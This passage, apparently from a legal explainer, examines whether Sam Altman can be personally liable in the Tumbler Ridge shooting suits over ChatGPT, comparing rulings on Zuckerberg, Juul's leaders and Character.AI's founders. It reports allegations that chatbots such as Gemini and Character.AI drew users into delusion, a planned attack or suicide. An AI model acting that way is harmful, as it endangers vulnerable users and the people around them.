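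The reports on Florida's suit mention no settlement, dismissal of Altman or agreement to drop him. It is unclear whether any California state judge has ruled on his personal liability in the 2025 suits. Such a ruling would not bind Judge Corley, but she would probably consider it, since those suits rest on the same launch allegations and probably the same state law. A decision to keep him in a state case would be of limited help to the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, because California's state courts accept less detailed complaints than federal courts do.

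A judge dismissed a sexual abuse lawsuit by Altman's sister against him in October 2026, according to KSL's *US judge dismisses Sam Altman's sister's sexual abuse lawsuit*. Altman denies the accusation. That case and Elon Musk's suit against him concern other kinds of conduct and have no bearing on his liability for injuries linked to ChatGPT.

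## How courts have treated other technology executives

Injured people rarely seem to sue technology executives personally, and the few public rulings on such claims differ. In the Northern District of California, where the Tumbler Ridge cases are pending, one judge dismissed Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, from 25 suits over social media. Another let fraud and negligence claims proceed against the founders of the e-cigarette maker Juul. The Juul founders had allegedly done what the plaintiffs were suing over, while the most specific decision alleged against Zuckerberg concerned something else.

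### Where executives are routine defendants

Investors who sue a company often name its executives as defendants. Under US securities law, a person who controls a company is liable for its violations unless he acted in good faith and did nothing to bring them about. An investor can therefore base a claim on an executive's control of the company, whereas control alone is not enough in an injury case.

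Zuckerberg has faced several investor suits. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) allowed part of one to continue over alleged misstatements by Meta and its senior executives about the harms of its platforms. The same court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), issued by a different judge, allowed part of another suit to continue, this one by people who bought Facebook shares in 2017 and 2018. That suit names Zuckerberg and two other executives, Sheryl Sandberg and David Wehner.

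Shareholders also sue directors over how they handle the company's money. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nick Pritzker Hit With New Lawsuit Over Juul Corporate Bailout* (2024), Juul's shareholders sued the director Nick Pritzker, along with the founders and other directors, and accused him of siphoning off hundreds of millions of dollars through the terms of a rescue loan. Such cases are a poor guide to how a court would treat a claim over a shooting.

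Government agencies can also hold executives personally liable more easily than injured people can. *FTC Take Note* (2024), by the law firm ZwillGen, describes the test for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law. The agency must show that an executive took part in a deceptive practice or had authority to control it. It must also show that he knew about the deception, was recklessly indifferent to the truth, or suspected fraud and avoided finding out. ZwillGen calls this very similar to the test in Zuckerberg's case, but the FTC's is easier to meet because it can show authority to control the practice instead of participation.

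The FTC once used this power mainly against small businesses whose owners made every decision. By 2024, ZwillGen reports, the agency was routinely asking the companies it investigated to identify the people responsible. That year the founders of NGL, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, joined their company in a $5 million settlement with the FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney. In September 2025 the FTC sued the maker of a similar app, Sendit, and its chief executive, Hunter Rice. Florida's suit against Altman partly fits this group, although it relies on state law.

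A criminal case against an executive requires an offense that covers the executive's conduct. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, in August 2024. The preliminary charges included complicity in crimes that users committed through Telegram and refusing to give the authorities information they requested. Durov denies wrongdoing. In February 2026, Paris prosecutors summoned Elon Musk for questioning in an investigation of his social network, X, and its chatbot, Grok.

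The charge that Durov withheld information is a little like the accusation over the referral decision, except that French investigators had asked Telegram for the information. Nobody has suggested that the RCMP asked OpenAI about Jesse Van Rootselaar before the attack.

American prosecutors can occasionally rely on an executive's position to establish guilt. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a Baltimore warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem and did not. That doctrine applies to a few heavily regulated fields, such as food and drugs. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have no comparable rule for chatbots, so they have to prove what Altman did or knew.

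### How unusual injury claims are

The evidence that personal injury claims against technology executives are rare comes from examples, the best of which is the litigation over social media addiction. Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Avoids Personal Liability in Meta Addiction Suits* describes the suits against Mark Zuckerberg as a small subset of more than 1,000 in California's state and federal courts. Twenty-five suits would be less than 2.5 percent of that total.

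By contrast, all 41 Tumbler Ridge suits name Altman. Counting the other ChatGPT cases, he is a defendant in more than twice as many suits as Zuckerberg was in that litigation.

Plaintiffs often do not sue the chief executive, even one closely identified with the product. Musk promoted Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, for years. When a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million in August 2025 over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, he was not a defendant.

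Edelson PC, which filed the first Tumbler Ridge suits against Altman, appears not to have sued Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in a March 2026 case over Google's chatbot, Gemini. The case concerns the death of Jonathan Gavalas, 36, who used Gemini. According to Edelson PC, the chatbot drew him into a delusional world and led him to attempt a mass-casualty attack near Miami International Airport before he killed himself. The firm's summary lists Altman among the defendants in the Adams and Tumbler Ridge cases but mentions no Google executive in the Gavalas case.

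The difference probably has more to do with what lawyers could find out before suing than with the law. Journalists had already reported on how OpenAI rushed the GPT-4o launch, which gave the plaintiffs a basis for a personal claim. Altman's fame may also have helped.

### Zuckerberg's first win

The 25 suits against Zuckerberg were before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. She was overseeing hundreds of cases in which young people and their families accused Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap of designing their platforms for compulsive use. She later dismissed the trademark claims against Altman.

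The plaintiffs' master complaint contained 15 theories of liability, but they used only two against Zuckerberg: fraudulent concealment and misrepresentation, and negligent concealment and misrepresentation. They accused him personally of hiding the dangers of Facebook and Instagram but not of designing a dangerous product. They supported the accusation with nearly identical text in all 25 suits.

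Mark Zuckerberg won his motion to dismiss in April 2024, though the court allowed the plaintiffs to amend their claims. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant Mark Zuckerberg's Motion to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* (2024) shows that the plaintiffs were by then relying only on what he had left out, and no longer on anything false he had said. Leaving something out is wrongful only if the speaker had a duty to disclose it, so they had to explain why he owed that duty to each of them.

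The plaintiffs gave three reasons: Mark Zuckerberg knew far more than they did about the harm to children, he had told the public only part of the story, and he was famous. On the last point, they argued that he had accepted Meta's duty to its customers by becoming "Silicon Valley's approximation of a philosopher king".

Gonzalez Rogers found no support for these arguments in the laws of the 13 states where the plaintiffs had mainly used Meta's platforms. The cases on superior knowledge and half-truths involved people who had done business together or had some special relationship, and none of the plaintiffs had dealt with Zuckerberg himself. She also refused to create a duty to disclose for anyone the public might recognize.

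Altman could use this part of the ruling if the plaintiffs argued that he owed them a warning because he was the public face of ChatGPT. The Tumbler Ridge victims had no more personal relationship with him than Meta's young users had with Zuckerberg. But a duty to disclose facts to customers is different from a duty to protect people from a violent user, so the ruling doesn't settle whether OpenAI or Altman had to call the police.

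### Zuckerberg's second win

At oral argument, the plaintiffs began to make a different case, that Zuckerberg had taken part in Meta's concealment even if he owed them no duty of his own. They had barely briefed this theory, so the judge let them set it out in a single addition to their complaints.

The next hearing seemed to go well for the plaintiffs. Zuckerberg's lawyers had argued that he was too remote from the alleged wrong, and Gonzalez Rogers agreed that many chief executives are hands-off. But *Judge Questions Zuckerberg's Bid To Dodge Liability In MDL* (Atkins, 2024) reported in July that she added, "it's not clear to me that Mr. Zuckerberg is one of them". Four months later, she ruled for him again.

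Courthouse News' *Zuckerberg scores win in sprawling case over addictive nature of Facebook, Instagram* reports that the plaintiffs mainly argued that Zuckerberg controlled the platforms' development, knew about the risks, rejected proposals to spend more on child safety, and made misleading public statements. Their most specific example was from 2020, when he allegedly stepped in to stop a ban on camera filters that imitate plastic surgery, although almost two dozen experts supported the ban.

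If that is true, Zuckerberg personally overruled people who were worried about children's safety. The allegation still didn't help the plaintiffs, because they were suing him for hiding the risks, and allowing a filter doesn't hide anything. According to Products Liability Law Reporter's *Court dismisses several direct claims against Mark Zuckerberg* (2025), the judge said the plaintiffs had not alleged, for example, that he told an employee to suppress an internal report that Meta was going to disclose.

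The plaintiffs had also called Zuckerberg the "guiding spirit" behind the concealment (Deccan Herald, 2024). Gonzalez Rogers answered that "control of corporate activity alone is insufficient". According to ZwillGen, she feared their theory would "dissolve the distinction between a chief executive and the corporation". The theory could have made Zuckerberg liable for failing to publish any unfavorable report he received.

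The ruling helps Altman less than the result suggests. California was not among the 13 states, so the judge did not apply *Frances T.*, under which an officer can be liable for failing to deal with a physical danger he knew about. She also didn't decide whether Zuckerberg could be liable for approving a dangerous design. If the plaintiffs had sued him for that, the filter decision would have been much better evidence.

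She left open the possibility that discovery would show "a more active participation and direction" on his part in the concealment. The plaintiffs had tried hard to find specific facts but still lacked the one they needed.

Zuckerberg did testify before a jury in a separate group of cases, in state court in Los Angeles. In March 2026 the jurors found Meta and Google liable for harming a teenager's mental health, with a verdict of $6 million. According to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*, they didn't find his testimony credible. A chief executive's testimony can therefore damage his company's defense even if he isn't personally liable, and OpenAI faces that risk even if Judge Corley dismisses the claims against Altman.

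### State suits against Zuckerberg

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta and Zuckerberg in late 2023, after an undercover investigation into the sexual exploitation of children on Meta's platforms. In May 2024, Judge Bryan Biedscheid granted Zuckerberg's request to be dismissed from the case but let the state's claims against Meta continue (Fortune, 2024). The District of Columbia had sued Zuckerberg separately in 2022, but that suit was about users' data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

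The New Mexico result matters more here because the claim against Zuckerberg failed even though a public plaintiff brought it in state court. Florida is relying on both of those features in its case against Altman. The comparison is only rough, because Florida's complaint contains more about Altman personally, including his own promotion of ChatGPT.

### The Juul founders and directors

Juul's leaders fared much worse in court than Zuckerberg did, but Juul sold e-cigarettes, which are much easier to treat as a product than a chatbot is.

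In July 2021 Judge William Orrick in San Francisco ruled on test cases brought by 19 people, aged 15 to 27, from 14 states. They alleged that Juul had misled them about how addictive its products were, for example by selling pods that contained much more nicotine than the labels stated. Juul's founders, James Monsees and Adam Bowen, replied that they had not personally taken part in testing, designing, marketing or selling the e-cigarettes.

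Orrick disagreed, finding that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that both men "engaged in acts that had the intent and impact of misleading the public", according to Courthouse News. In the wider litigation, the plaintiffs described Bowen as a developer of Juul's nicotine formula and Monsees as the chief executive behind its youthful launch campaign in 2015. They also cited Monsees's testimony to Congress in 2019 that the company had never wanted underage customers.

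Those allegations fit the plaintiffs' claims that Juul had deceived them about its products, because the plaintiffs could point to the founders' own part in making the products and in what the public heard about them.

The case against three directors, Nicholas Pritzker, Hoyoung Huh and Riaz Valani, was less direct. They said they had no direct role in the alleged wrongdoing, but Orrick mostly kept them in the case too, because of their positions and their control over the board and the managers. They had allegedly used that control to keep Juul's youth market growing until the tobacco company Altria invested $12.8 billion in 2018.

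The plaintiffs based their claims on the three directors' conduct as well as their job titles. They alleged that the three had effectively run Juul through a board committee after Monsees stepped down as chief executive in 2015, and had overridden other directors who wanted to scale back the marketing to young people.

In October 2020 Orrick had dismissed claims under the federal racketeering law because they were not specific enough. The plaintiffs rewrote them with more detail, and in April 2021 he let them proceed. According to Courthouse News, he found that the new version showed how the alleged scheme worked and who was involved, particularly through new allegations about Altria and the three directors.

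Orrick did dismiss the strict liability claims against Juul's founders and directors, because the law did not extend a manufacturer's product liability to the people who ran it. In January 2022, he also dismissed claims against the three directors under state product liability statutes in four test cases, because those laws were meant for manufacturers and sellers (Mealey's, 2022). Both rulings support Altman's position on strict liability, although neither interpreted California law.

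No jury decided whether Juul's founders or directors were liable. The company agreed in December 2022 to settle thousands of cases, and the settlement also covered its leaders.

### Why the two judges may have differed

The Juul directors remained defendants largely because they controlled the company, but Zuckerberg was dismissed from his case because control was not enough to make him personally liable. The two rulings are hard to fully reconcile.

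State law only partly explains the different results. Connecticut, Georgia, New York, North Carolina and Virginia appear on both lists, and their rules on personal liability did not change much between 2021 and 2024, so the same law could plausibly have produced both results.

The nature of the claims explains more. Orrick considered negligence as well as fraud, and a director can be negligent by letting a harmful practice continue. Gonzalez Rogers considered only concealment, for which she expected to see an order to conceal something. The Juul plaintiffs also described a purpose the directors had pursued for several years, while the Zuckerberg plaintiffs pointed to a series of separate decisions and statements.

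The judges may have differed over how much detail to require before discovery. Orrick thought many of the leaders' arguments should wait until there was more evidence. Gonzalez Rogers also recognized that discovery might produce more evidence, but she dismissed the claims anyway. Judge Corley doesn't have to follow either judge, because one district judge's ruling does not bind another.

### The Character.AI founders

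*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the closest of these cases in subject because it concerned a chatbot and a death. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI's fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Tech Justice Law, which represented the family, lists wrongful death, strict liability and negligence among the claims.

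Garcia alleged that the founders had "personally coded and designed a substantial portion" of the model and had directed employees, according to the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). She also said that they had left Google to get around its safety rules, after it refused to release a chatbot they had worked on there. In August 2024 Google rehired them as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal, which she said left behind "a shell of a company".

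The last allegation suggests a practical reason to sue founders. If the company might be unable to pay, plaintiffs may need to recover money from the people who profited from it. This reason is weaker for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, because OpenAI has far more money.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway did not dismiss the claims against the founders, but her ruling on them was narrow. The founders had argued that a Florida court had no power over them. Garcia conceded that neither Florida's statute on out-of-state defendants nor the US Constitution's due process guarantee gave the court that power directly, but she argued that the founders and the company were really the same, so the court's power over the company extended to them.

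That argument requires facts that justify piercing the corporate veil, including that the founders had used the company for an improper purpose. Conway thought Garcia's allegations could "conceivably" support it. The founders had filed no sworn statements on the point because they hadn't realized Garcia was making the argument. Conway gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence about jurisdiction and said the founders could then challenge it again.

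Conway did not rule in the order that the court had jurisdiction over the founders, although Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law wrote that it did because the founders had worked on the chatbot themselves. In the part of the order on the founders, she also didn't decide whether their work on the model made them personally liable for Sewell's death.

The judge did reject the founders' argument that Garcia had lumped the defendants together. The pleading was "not a model of clarity", but it gave each of them fair notice, partly because Garcia alleged that they had all worked on the product. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could cite this ruling to defend the phrase "Altman and his leadership team", but it would help them only a little because they admit they don't know which leaders took part in the referral decision.

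Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI. Google's employees had studied the dangers of the model on which the chatbot was allegedly based, and she thought this could show that the company knew about the defect. Google had also supplied computing services suited to Character.AI's needs, unlike the ordinary accounts that Twitter gave its users in *Taamneh*. But employees' internal reports are much better evidence of what their company knew than of what its chief executive knew.

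Shazeer renewed his motion, and Garcia's lawyers opposed it on September 8, 2025, according to a footnote in Garcia's Senate testimony (2025). In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle her case and others brought by families in Texas, Colorado and New York on undisclosed terms. The settlement apparently came before any final ruling on whether the Florida court had jurisdiction over the founders.

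The founders had raised the same objection in Texas. According to MLex's *Character.AI co-founders seek dismissal from chatbot child safety litigation in Texas* (2025), Shazeer told a federal court there that the plaintiffs had alleged no connection between him, the state and the facts of the case.

The law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like Garcia's could give plaintiffs "false hope" about how such cases will end. The settlement shows that suing founders can be part of a successful strategy, but not that Garcia would have won against them.

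### Altman's position beside theirs

The table compares these claims with the two main allegations against Altman.

| Executive | Alleged personal act | Legal theory | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, April 2024 | Left the risks to children out of public statements | Fraudulent and negligent concealment | Judge dismissed the claims but allowed an amendment | He had no relationship with the plaintiffs that created a duty to disclose |
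| Zuckerberg, November 2024 | Controlled the platforms, rejected safety proposals and kept cosmetic-surgery filters | Taking part in Meta's concealment | Judge dismissed the claims | No allegation that he directed anyone to hide information |
| Zuckerberg, New Mexico | Ran a company whose platforms allegedly exposed children to exploitation | State enforcement | Judge dismissed him and kept Meta | Not reported in detail |
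| Monsees and Bowen, Juul | Helped create the product and mislead the public about it | Fraud and negligence | Most claims survived, then the company settled | Their own acts matched the alleged deception |
| Pritzker, Huh and Valani, Juul | Used their control to keep the youth market growing | Fraud and negligence | Most claims survived, then the company settled | They allegedly controlled the managers and the strategy |
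| Juul's founders and directors | Led the manufacturer | Strict product liability | Judge dismissed the claims | The law did not extend a manufacturer's liability to its leaders |
| Shazeer and De Freitas, Character.AI | Coded and designed much of the model | Product liability, negligence and wrongful death | Judge let the case continue for the time being, then they settled | She allowed more evidence on jurisdiction and did not decide their personal liability |
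| Altman, launch decision | Set the GPT-4o release date, cut testing and overruled staff | Mainly negligent design | Pending | |
| Altman, referral decision | Rejected a police referral or approved the refusal | Mainly negligent failure to tell the police | Pending | |

The launch allegations make Altman's case more like the Juul founders' than Zuckerberg's, because the plaintiffs are suing partly over his alleged haste. The plaintiffs who relied on Zuckerberg's filter decision alleged an equally specific act but used it to support the wrong claim.

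However, the young people in the Juul cases were suing over a product they had used themselves, so Orrick did not have to consider whether the founders' conduct had influenced a third person who then committed a crime. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can use his ruling to help show that Altman took part in the launch, but not to connect the launch to the shooting.

The referral allegations may or may not meet Gonzalez Rogers's standard. The Province says that Altman and other leaders overruled a recommendation to call the police. That is the kind of specific decision she was looking for, provided the Province can support it with facts about Altman himself. Deidre Rushlow's inference that Altman approved the refusal is much weaker, because Gonzalez Rogers rejected a similar inference from Zuckerberg's general control over Meta.

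Rushlow's lawyers would do better to cite the Juul directors, whom Orrick kept in the case partly because of their control of the company. But it is easier to believe that three directors who allegedly ran Juul knew about its main marketing strategy than that Altman knew about one user's account.
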